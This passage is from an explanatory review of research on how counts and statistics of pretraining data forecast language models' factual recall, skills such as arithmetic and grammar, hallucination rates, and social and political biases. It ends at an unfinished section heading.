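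The wording of the passages may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities, instead of calling one of them "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was greatest for facts with more than 1,000 passages and absent for the rarest facts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a forecaster should count explicit and indirect mentions separately.

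Models also get some facts right that have no matches at all. *From Data to Knowledge* reports on eight small models trained on Wikipedia, using the curve

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α,

where x is the number of sentences that mention both entities and α measures how efficiently a model learns. At x = 0 the formula gives 12%. This may look like learning without evidence, but the test was multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses. Knowing related facts can also narrow the options, and the search missed any fact spread over two sentences. The 12% is therefore an upper limit on what the models had learned indirectly, and probably a loose one.

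The same formula underestimates accuracy on common facts. For the model with the highest α, 0.12, it predicts 62% accuracy at 1,000 matches and 78% at 100,000, but the model's measured accuracy on facts with at least 1,024 matches was 85%. A curve fitted to all facts at once mostly reflects the rare ones because there are so many more of them. A forecaster should therefore check the fit separately on rare and common facts.

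The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size, probably because their tests differed in difficulty. In *From Data to Knowledge*, larger models did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 matches but not on more frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that had at least 100 shared passages and made little difference below that. The first study had models choose from a list, which is easier than producing a name, as the second required. Scores for frequent facts were therefore already close to the maximum in the first study, while scores for rare facts were still close to zero in the second. Size seems to help most when scores are between these extremes, as it did in Li's tiers.

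A deeper problem is that a model can learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, wrote two sets of texts about invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One set stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. The other gave each of several cities a color and then said that the capital was the green one, so that the country appeared equally often with the right city and the wrong ones.

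The researchers then continued training existing models on one set or the other. With either set, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model answered every direct question correctly. But on multiple-choice questions it scored 58.2% after training on the direct statements and 98.8% after training on the color puzzles. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the scores were 38.8% and 92.5%. Models trained on the direct statements gave the city's name almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is".

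A co-occurrence count would rank the two sets in the wrong order, since it doesn't distinguish the capital from the other cities in the color puzzles. The experiment used only 20 pairs of facts, and its models had already finished pretraining, so the effect may be weaker in a large and varied corpus. But it gives a good reason to forecast direct recall and reasoning with a fact separately, since a count may work well for one and badly for the other.

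### Repetition, spacing and paraphrase

A total count also doesn't show when the mentions occur. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added passages about invented people and places. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the missing words in 1,800 test sentences.

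Each exposure raised the probability immediately, but it fell as the model trained on other text. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains also faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two methods had similar results. This complicates the advice to include duplicates in an exposure count, because ten copies of a page may have no more lasting effect than ten paraphrases, even if each copy teaches the model more at first.

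Chang and colleagues describe forgetting with a simple law. If R is the share of the improvement that remains, then between times t₁ and t₂ after the last peak,

change in R ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁),

so a larger a means faster forgetting. For memorized sentences at an early checkpoint, a was 0.26 after exact repeats and 0.20 after paraphrases. The advantage of paraphrasing was smaller at the latest checkpoint, and it reversed on test sentences that required combining several statements. Paraphrase seems to help, but not by a fixed amount that a forecaster could apply everywhere.

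If mentions of a fact are far enough apart, the model will lose all of its improvement from one mention before the next, and it may never learn the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models miss rare facts. This implies that adding unrelated text to a corpus can make a rare fact harder to learn by spreading out its mentions, even if their number stays the same. The threshold is a hypothesis, however, because it comes from extending the forgetting law beyond the measurements.

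How much a model learns from each exposure depends on the training setup. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a model late in training gained no more than the same model earlier on. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 sped up forgetting and made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter.

Forgetting was also slower late in training, because training was by then making smaller changes to the weights. This may help explain why a model later studied by Gottesman and colleagues learned the highest percentage of facts in its last 20,000 steps, when the changes were smallest. The best period varied by type of fact, though, and was between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for religions. A developer who controls the order of the data could therefore forecast recall better from a schedule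 of each fact's mentions than from their total number.

### Facts that appear only once

A developer can also use counts to estimate a minimum error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the original argument, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The argument starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, to estimate the chance that the next such statement will be about someone new. The reasoning is that if many items have turned up only once, there must be many more that have not turned up yet. About 20% of the birthday statements made by a model that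 imitates the text faithfully will therefore be about unfamiliar people. The model cannot work out their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong.

For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the number of facts that appear once, divided by N, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers it assigns a probability above 1/E with how often those answers occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two rates differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

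The usual summary of the result understates how much the correction for sample size matters. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. The lower bound can't be raised much, since Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s.

The proof assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that the corpus contains no errors, and that there is only one way to write each fact. It also assumes that people ask about things in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Allowing errors in the corpus and several ways to write each fact would probably raise the error rate. Allowing the answers to be related could lower it, since a model can often infer a fact from others. For example, a person's name is a better clue to their nationality than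 to their birthday.

The floor applies only to a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could look up answers in a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make a mistake. But pretraining rewards matching the statistics of the training text, which such a program would not do. Post-training can move a model away from those statistics. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. So the share of facts that appear only once helps forecast a base model's errors, but it puts no lower limit on an assistant's.

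Other researchers have questioned how useful the bound is for forecasting in practice. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried using it as an equation to predict the error rate, and found that the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. Miscalibration is also hard to measure when the true distribution of facts is unknown. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the original bound guarantees nothing once the corpus grows too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Avoiding this requires also assuming that no missing fact is much more likely to come up than the rest.

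A model can make many errors even when the floor is low. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that models have no statistical need to invent article references, because other publications cite the articles and so few references appear only once. Yet in Smith and colleagues' tests, an automated checker could not verify 42% of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, or 13% of those from one with 405 billion. The smaller model's correct answers were mostly famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the larger model. Frequency also affects the form of the errors. Qwen3 8B, one of the weakest models, listed an author called Smith for each of the 24 topics.

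## Forecasting skills that depend on more than matching text

A model can recall a fact only if the training text contained some clue to it, so it makes sense to count that text. Skills are harder to forecast because they should also work on cases that the corpus doesn't contain. Few documents mention 47 × 38, but a model that can multiply should still get the answer right. Counts can also help forecast skills, as long as the forecaster knows whether the model will rely on matching text, a shortcut or a general method.

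### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning about shortcuts in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then tested GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-weight model trained on that corpus, on arithmetic questions. The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Their "performance gap" is the model's accuracy on questions whose first number is in the most frequent tenth, minus its accuracy on questions whose first number is in the least frequent tenth.

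Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, with a gap of 78 points between common and rarer numbers. It got 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, the model's pretraining data.

A program for long multiplication would do as well with 23 as with 24, so GPT-J was not reliably following one. It may still have had an unreliable method that failed more often on less familiar numbers, rather than only memorized products. Frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably common in text. The test used only about 100 first numbers, or about ten per group, so a few easy ones could explain much of the gap. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may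 have missed confounders of this kind.

The gap also depends on how hard the task is. Given 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly, so there was no gap. It converted years to months correctly 57% of the time, with a gap of 59 points. When it had to infer from the examples that "#" meant multiplication, accuracy rose from 3% with 2 examples to 11% with 16, and the gap rose from 14 to 40 points. But the gap can't be large when a model gets almost everything wrong, so its growth is weak evidence that the model came to rely more on frequency. Number counts are therefore most useful for predicting which problems a model will fail when it can solve some of them but not others.

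### Three ways to compare two countries

To find out whether a model has learned a method, researchers need questions on which the method and the shortcuts give different answers. In the comparison of France and Brazil from Chan and colleagues, a model that relies on frequency will choose France, one that compares areas will choose Brazil, and one that relies on position will choose whichever country comes first or last.

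A single answer can't identify the strategy, because a model that chooses Brazil may simply favor the last name. The researchers therefore asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices. For a question that names A and then B, it estimates

P(model chooses A) = σ(p + f · log₁₀[mentions(A)/mentions(B)] + v · log₁₀[area(A)/area(B)]).

The coefficients f and v measure how closely the choices follow frequency and true area. The two logarithms are 0.50 and −1.19 when France comes first in the question. Putting Brazil first reverses their signs but leaves p unchanged, so p measures any general preference for the first or second name.

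The researchers compared the strategies' importance at each checkpoint by removing one term at a time from the regression and measuring how much worse it predicted the choices. If it predicts 90% of them with all three terms and 72% without area, then area has a "drop-one accuracy" of 18 points. This measure can understate a strategy's importance when two terms overlap. Larger countries tend to have more mentions, so frequency and area often predict the same choice, and keeping one partly makes up for removing the other.

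The small models trained for 7,560 steps. Only the share of synthetic comparison sentences in their training text varied.

| Share of synthetic comparisons | Frequency | Position | True area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Not learned |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts to the end | Not learned |
| 0.1% | Same | A shorter phase | Emerges around step 2,500 |
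| 1% | Same | No phase | Emerges within 1,000 steps |

At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, the 0.01% mix has about 5,000 comparisons per pass through the data, while there are more than 23,000 possible pairs of countries. The 1% mix has about 500,000, enough for a model to memorize many of the answers. To test this, the researchers trained another model on a 1% mix that left out a fifth of the pairs. True area came to predict this model's choices on the missing pairs about as well as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But each country still appeared in other comparisons, and the model could have learned a ranking by size from those without knowing any areas. The regression would look the same in either case.

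The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four runs, which suggested that something in the natural text caused it. The runs with evened-out mentions support this, because cutting the ratio between the most and least mentioned countries from about 6,800 to 11 almost eliminated the frequency phase. For comparisons of people's birth years, though, evening out the synthetic sentences had more effect than evening out the natural text, perhaps because natural text mentions most people rarely. Changing only the counts is also hard. For example, replacing articles on American politics with articles on tropical fruit in Madagascar changes the topics in the training text as well as how often each country is mentioned.

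The OLMo 2 models' training data contained no synthetic comparisons. Chan and colleagues tested the models on nine kinds of comparison, such as the release years of films, with one test of each kind asking for the larger item and another asking for the smaller. At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency best explained the choices in 15 of the 18 tests. These included eight of the nine tests that asked for the smaller item, where the more famous name is usually wrong, so the model was relying on frequency rather than on knowledge of answers that happened to match it.

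When comparing countries by area, the 32-billion-weight model began to follow the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model after about a trillion. The 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models never did. The smallest model got 67% of the comparisons right after 5 billion tokens, 44% after 693 billion and 61% at the end of this stage of training. Its score probably fell to 44% because it switched from the frequency shortcut, which often happens to give the right answer, to the position shortcut, which doesn't.

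Mention counts alone would have predicted the early answers of all these models fairly well, but not which models eventually learned to compare. The amount of text that demonstrates comparison is a better predictor of that, but it has to pass a threshold before a model learns the skill. In the small runs, the threshold was between 0.01% and 0.1% for sentences that exactly matched the test. Comparisons in natural text come in many forms and are much harder to count, and the results for OLMo 2 suggest that the amount a model needs also depends on its size. Mention counts remain somewhat useful late in training, when the small models still did better if the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

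### Grammar without direct examples

If models can learn a skill from related text, they should still learn at least some of it when researchers delete every direct example from the training data. Grammar is convenient for testing this because software can find most instances of a construction. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which combine a singular article with a plural noun, and detected 2,448 of them in a corpus of 100 million words.

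To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the detected phrases still passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four comparisons share the same correct phrase, so a model that scored phrases at random would pass 20% of the items, which is still well below 47%.

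The researchers also replaced the deleted phrases with a scrambled form, "five beautiful a days". Models that trained on the scrambled form passed only 37% of the equivalent tests on it. Other models did better on the real construction without ever seeing it, presumably because the rest of English helped them learn it. Some of that help seems to come from phrases such as "a few days is all we need", in which a plural also acts as a single unit. When the researchers deleted these too, the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting an equal amount of other text had little effect.

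*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to 15 grammatical phenomena. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". This took out 18.5% of the corpus's sentences, but accuracy at choosing the right verb fell only from 81.3% to 74.2%. Deletion generally had small effects on both transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The transformers were better at predicting text but no better at generalizing to the missing constructions, so a forecaster who knew only the two designs' average loss would have wrongly expected the transformers to generalize better.

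To identify the indirect evidence, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to choose, for each of the 15 phenomena, the 60,000 sentences that most supported it without containing it. They then trained again without these sentences but with the direct examples. Accuracy on every phenomenon fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the median difference was 12 points. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which can help a model choose between "themselves" and "itself" in more complicated sentences.

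A word search would have missed much of this evidence. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test hurt the model's performance less than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences tended to share structure with the test, and they met the structural conditions for a phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. However, Dai and colleagues needed a trained model to find them, so the method explains a skill after the model has acquired it. Forecasting a skill would require turning the structural pattern into a rule and applying it to a new corpus.

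Some constructions seem to need direct examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, deleted four constructions from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the larger corpora, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four. For example, with the largest corpus, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally require a negative sentence, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had picked constructions they expected to depend on specific examples, and they trained each model only once, so the earlier results still stand. But those results came from corpora of 100 million words or fewer, and in this study the damage from deletion generally grew with the corpus. Indirect evidence may therefore account for less of what large models know about grammar than the small experiments imply.

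Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added text instead of deleting it and reached a more negative conclusion. They inserted sentences with invented words into a 16-million-word corpus, up to 100 times each. In one example, the model had to learn that an invented name goes with "herself". Direct evidence was the test sentence itself ("has devoted herself"). Lexically indirect evidence kept the structure but changed the other words ("is painting herself"), and syntactically indirect evidence changed the structure as well ("judges her work"). Direct evidence generally worked, lexically indirect evidence worked for about half of the seven grammatical patterns, and syntactically indirect evidence rarely worked.

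These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the deletion studies mostly tested familiar words in an unfamiliar construction, while Oba and colleagues tested unfamiliar words in familiar constructions. A model could have learned how "herself" works but not the new person's gender. The invented words were also bare tags, with no spelling to use as a clue. When the researchers used word-like inventions with a normal plural "s", models scored between 81% and 91% on three of the patterns before any training on the words. A low count therefore seems to be a worse sign for learning a particular word than for learning a grammatical rule that thousands of words share.

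### Phrases, words and test scores

Most benchmarks mix recall with skill. To separate the two, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured how closely the Pythia models' answers follow phrase counts in the Pile. They paired phrases from each question with phrases of related meaning from its answer. In translation, for instance, a pair is a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. For a question phrase x and an answer phrase y, the counts give the estimate

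P(y | x) = (co-occurrences of x and y in a document) / (occurrences of x).

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the models gave to the same answer phrases. The correlation was highest for TriviaQA, lower for the broad MMLU exam, and not statistically significant for translation. Larger models performed better on all the tasks, but their probabilities followed the phrase counts more closely only on TriviaQA.

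Wang and colleagues call a high correlation memorization and a low one generalization. But a low correlation could also mean that the phrase pairs miss the text that taught the skill. Ruis and colleagues (2025), for example, trace reasoning partly to documents that demonstrate procedures, which need not share any phrases with the answer. The evidence on mathematics is especially weak. The Pythia models solved under 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, so Wang and colleagues scored how closely the models' working resembled the reference solutions.

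Among models with more than 410 million weights, performance on all four tasks generally improved with the number of matching phrase pairs. These counts may therefore help forecast which questions a model will do better on, even when they can't forecast the wording of its answers.

Counts of single words can forecast some scores too. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which the first section introduced, compares the word frequencies Q(w) of a benchmark with the frequencies P(w) of a corpus, using

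cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w).

The cross-entropy is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus. If every test word became half as frequent in the corpus, it would rise by exactly one bit. *The Lexical Imprint* reports on models of three sizes trained from scratch on four corpora. Across ten benchmarks, the corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy, and cross-entropy was a better guide to accuracy than the corpora's reputations. The older C4 corpus had the lowest cross-entropy on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, and models trained on it beat those trained on two newer and more highly regarded corpora on both benchmarks.

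For a developer choosing between corpora, this forecast takes much less compute than training small proxy models on each. But it predicts a score on one test rather than a general skill. The researchers filtered DCLM, a web corpus, to keep the documents whose vocabulary best matched seven target tests. They then trained models with 1.34 billion weights on 70 billion tokens from the filtered corpus. Each one-bit reduction in cross-entropy was associated with a gain of about 14 percentage points on the target tests. Four other tests showed no such trend, although their vocabulary overlapped considerably with that of the targets. A developer could therefore use word counts to raise a benchmark score without making the model better at much else.

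The scoring method may also favor this statistic. On these benchmarks, the answer is whichever listed option the model assigns the highest probability, and word frequency directly affects that probability. The relationship could be weaker on tests that require a worked solution.

### The arrangement of the data

The statistics so far concern particular words, phrases or constructions. Other skills seem to depend on the shape of the whole data distribution. One is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Two solved examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication from 5% to 36%.

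Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning emerges when the training data contain many rare items and are "bursty", meaning that an item's appearances come in clusters. It is stronger when an item's meaning changes with the context. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) gives words with several senses, and synonyms, as everyday examples of such changes.

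Burstiness is easy to measure, but a total count doesn't reveal it. A name that appears 1,000 times in a corpus of a million documents could appear once in each of 1,000 documents or 20 times in each of 50. One simple measure is the variance of the count per document divided by its mean, which is about 1 in the first case and about 20 in the second.

When a rare name appears in clusters, a model can lower its loss on later mentions by using information from the earlier ones. Storing information about the name in its weights would help less, because so few documents contain it. This plausibly explains why clusters of rare items encourage a model to learn from its context, and why common, evenly spread items encourage it to memorize.

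In the early experiments, the two kinds of learning seemed to compete. Stephanie Chan and colleagues later found that a single model could do both if its data followed a skewed, Zipf-like distribution, as language does. Transformers developed in-context learning from these distributions but recurrent models didn't, so a forecast based on burstiness has to specify the model's architecture.

*Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* later used the same properties to guide its curation of video data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites research that identifies the diversity of pretraining tasks as another influence on in-context learning, and research in which the ability emerges during training and later fades. If the ability can fade, a forecast also needs to specify which checkpoint it applies to.

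Adjusting the distribution of pretraining data may improve one skill but weaken another. Evening out the mentions of countries helped small models learn to compare them. But such a change would also reduce rare items and skewed frequencies, which are among the properties that Stephanie Chan and colleagues link to in-context learning. Neither team measured both skills on the same corpus, so it is unclear how much improving one would weaken the other.

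## Forecasting social and political bias

Stereotypes should be easier to forecast than skills. Forecasting a skill requires guessing which text will teach it, but a stereotype is an association between words, which counts can measure directly. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model that learns to predict the corpus should learn the same association. Political opinions and favoritism between countries are harder to forecast because they depend on whole arguments and post-training may change them.

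### Comparing a model's associations with its corpus

Language models are usually thought to inherit bias from their corpora. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces this view to a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which helped establish it by showing that word embeddings reproduce gender and racial associations in the text. A word's embedding is a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Bladon and Bent reject the usual view for bias about countries.

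Embeddings mostly summarize co-occurrences, so they unsurprisingly mirror them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether full language models also mirror co-occurrences. It used two public sets of sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs in ten categories) and StereoSet (2,106 items in four). In one example, the stereotyped sentence describes Italy as full of "lazy" people and the other says "diligent". The model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length.

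For the corpus score, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence beyond chance, and counted two words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. For the example, the score is

corpus score = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent),

and a positive value means that the corpus favors the stereotype.

To keep common words from distorting the comparison, the researchers ranked the pairs on every measure and used linear regression to predict both sets of bias ranks from word frequencies and sentence lengths. They then correlated the parts of the bias ranks that the regressions did not predict. This partial correlation is positive if pairs with stronger stereotypes in the corpus also tend to produce stronger stereotypes in the model, after accounting for frequency and length.

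For OLMo 2 and Pythia models with a billion weights, the partial correlation was absent before training and significant on both tests from step 2,000 onward. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply early in pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through midtraining and post-training. In the two finished base models, the correlation was positive for most types of bias when each was analyzed separately, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The overall result therefore doesn't depend on one type, such as gender. Swapping pronouns in the corpus and then retraining tests cause more directly than this correlation does.

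The bias scores also rose early. OLMo 2's score on CrowS-Pairs was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 21 billion tokens and 59.7% after 4 trillion, so nearly two-thirds of the increase came in the first 0.5% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes along with the other co-occurrences they need to write fluently. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because many abilities improve quickly at the start of training.

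The scores before training also show that 50% is a poor definition of neutral. The untrained OLMo 2 model scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so these scores probably depend mostly on how the words split into tokens. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had risen to 43%. Measured against 50%, the trained model seems to favor sentences that contradict religious stereotypes, even though pretraining moved it a long way toward the stereotypes. A forecaster should therefore predict the change from the untrained score.

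### Choosing between corpora

The partial correlation compares sentence pairs within one corpus. A developer choosing between corpora needs to know how the bias score would change with the data, and the evidence for that is weaker. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models, each with a billion weights, that differed only in their training data. The CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, but the differences were hard to explain. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

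Some of these differences may be noise. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the comparison used one training run for each corpus. Scores varied by up to 3.9 points among ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance varied by up to 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so 19 points is a difference of 14 pairs. Forecasts for a single category need many more pairs than these tests provide.

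### Places associated with men and women

Su and colleagues provide a second test, using 62 kinds of place, such as kitchens, garages and hospitals. For each place, they retrieved 100,000 documents from C4 and counted the sentences that mention both the place and a word for women or men. English text often contains more words for men, so they divided each count by the total number of words for that gender associated with the place. If R is the resulting rate, the score for women is

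R(women) / [R(women) + R(men)].

Suppose the text about kitchens has 3,000 matching sentences out of 50,000 words for women, and 4,000 out of 100,000 words for men. The raw count is higher for men, but the rate is higher for women (6% versus 4%), so the score for women is 0.6.

In C4, words for women co-occurred disproportionately with private places, and words for men with public ones. Su and colleagues then asked six assistants whether men or women were more likely to be found in each place. The answers matched stereotypes about particular places, such as linking women with kitchens and men with garages. But only Phi-3 significantly associated private places with women overall. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 associated public places more with men, Phi-3 and Qwen2 associated them more with women, and the other two favored neither.

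One possible reason for the disagreement is that each model has a general tilt toward one gender. The Llama 3 base model favored men in every place, and instruction tuning moved some places toward women. A general tilt can hide a division between private and public places without changing which places a model associates most with women. The assistants largely agreed on that order, with correlations above 0.6 between every pair of models. Counts like these may therefore forecast how a model will rank places better than how strongly it will favor one gender overall. Another possible reason for the disagreement is that C4 is only a stand-in for the assistants' actual training data.

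### Why a model can look more biased than its corpus

Researchers often report that models amplify the bias in their data. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the Dolma corpus with over 3 million texts from OLMo models about 220 occupations. In the corpus, only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. The proportions in the base model's texts correlated strongly with those in the corpus, but women were slightly rarer still. Thaler and colleagues measured amplification as the average over occupations of

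(women's share in the model's texts) − (women's share in the corpus).

An average like this doesn't show whether a model shifts toward men in general or exaggerates stereotypes. Women account for 84.8% of the gendered associations of "homemaker" in the corpus. If a model lowered that share to 75%, it would shift toward men but weaken the stereotype.

The counting rules may also have contributed. In the corpus, Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation, but they discarded any generated text that contained words for both genders. Suppose 30% of gendered words refer to women and each generated text contains two such words, chosen independently. Then 9% of texts mention only women, 49% mention only men, and the other 42% are discarded. Women make up 9/58, or about 16%, of the remaining texts, even though the model has reproduced the 30%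 exactly. Real texts often mention only one person, so the true effect would be smaller.

Differences in wording between training captions and prompts can have a similar effect. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines Stable Diffusion, a model that learns to make pictures from captions. People often state someone's gender in a caption when it departs from the stereotype, as in "female mechanic", but researchers' prompts usually give only the occupation. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 captioned pictures of mechanics. If 100 captions say "female mechanic" and the other 900 give no gender, but 45 of those 900 pictures show women, then women appear in 14.5% of all the pictures but in only 5% of those with captions like the prompt "a mechanic". A model that shows women 5% of the time for that prompt matches the relevant pictures exactly, yet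 it appears to have made women almost three times rarer when compared with the full set.

Word counts from pretraining data could give a misleading forecast of a language model's gender bias, because a count for "engineer" includes phrases like "the first female engineer", while most test prompts leave gender out. The remedy is to compare prompts with similarly worded training text.

A model's measured bias also depends on how it chooses its words. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each word as often as its probability implies, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word. Su and colleagues scored bias from 0, for an even split between men and women, to 1, for always giving the same answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight chat model from 0.17 to 0.94. Lowering the temperature doesn't change what a model has learned, but it can make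 a model that slightly favors men answer "men" every time.

Su and colleagues also describe amplification relative to the real world, but their comparison for nursing homes is not good evidence of it. Men are about a third of nursing home residents in the United States, and the assistants gave "men" an average probability of only 2.2%. But the question was which gender is *more likely* to be found there. The correct answer is women, so a perfectly accurate model would give "men" a probability close to zero.

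### Political content before and after pretraining

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses classifiers instead of word counts to study political opinions. The researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from the training data of three model families, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, one acting as a tie-breaker, labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral includes documents with no political content.

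The researchers also measured positions on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and restricting migration. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

so 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones give +0.5. To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and instructions. The last column of the table is the correlation between the stances of the data and the model across the eight issues.

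| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
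| Olmo 3 preference comparisons | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The left-leaning skew is probably real. On a test set of news articles, the classifier identified 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones, so its misses would tend to make the skew look smaller. A separate check based on the known leanings of news websites also found a left-leaning skew in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. The exact ratios are less certain, because most web pages aren't political and the classifier's error rates on news may not apply to them.

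The correlations are less useful for forecasting than they look. Each rests on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia isn't statistically significant. More importantly, the stances of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3's stances would probably correlate about as well with RefinedWeb's, even though it did not train on RefinedWeb. A forecaster could do nearly as well by assuming that each new model will have the same opinions as the last one. A better test would use corpora with clearly different political leanings and check whether models trained on them differ in the same way.

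A model's size may also affect its politics. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the 38 statements of a German voting-advice tool. They placed the models on a scale where 0% is the center of the parliament's seating order and 100% is its leftmost party. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and the larger ones 22%. Exler and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from the training data. But models in the same family usually train on similar text, so the political balance of a corpus would not by itself predict the difference between sizes.

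### The case for post-training

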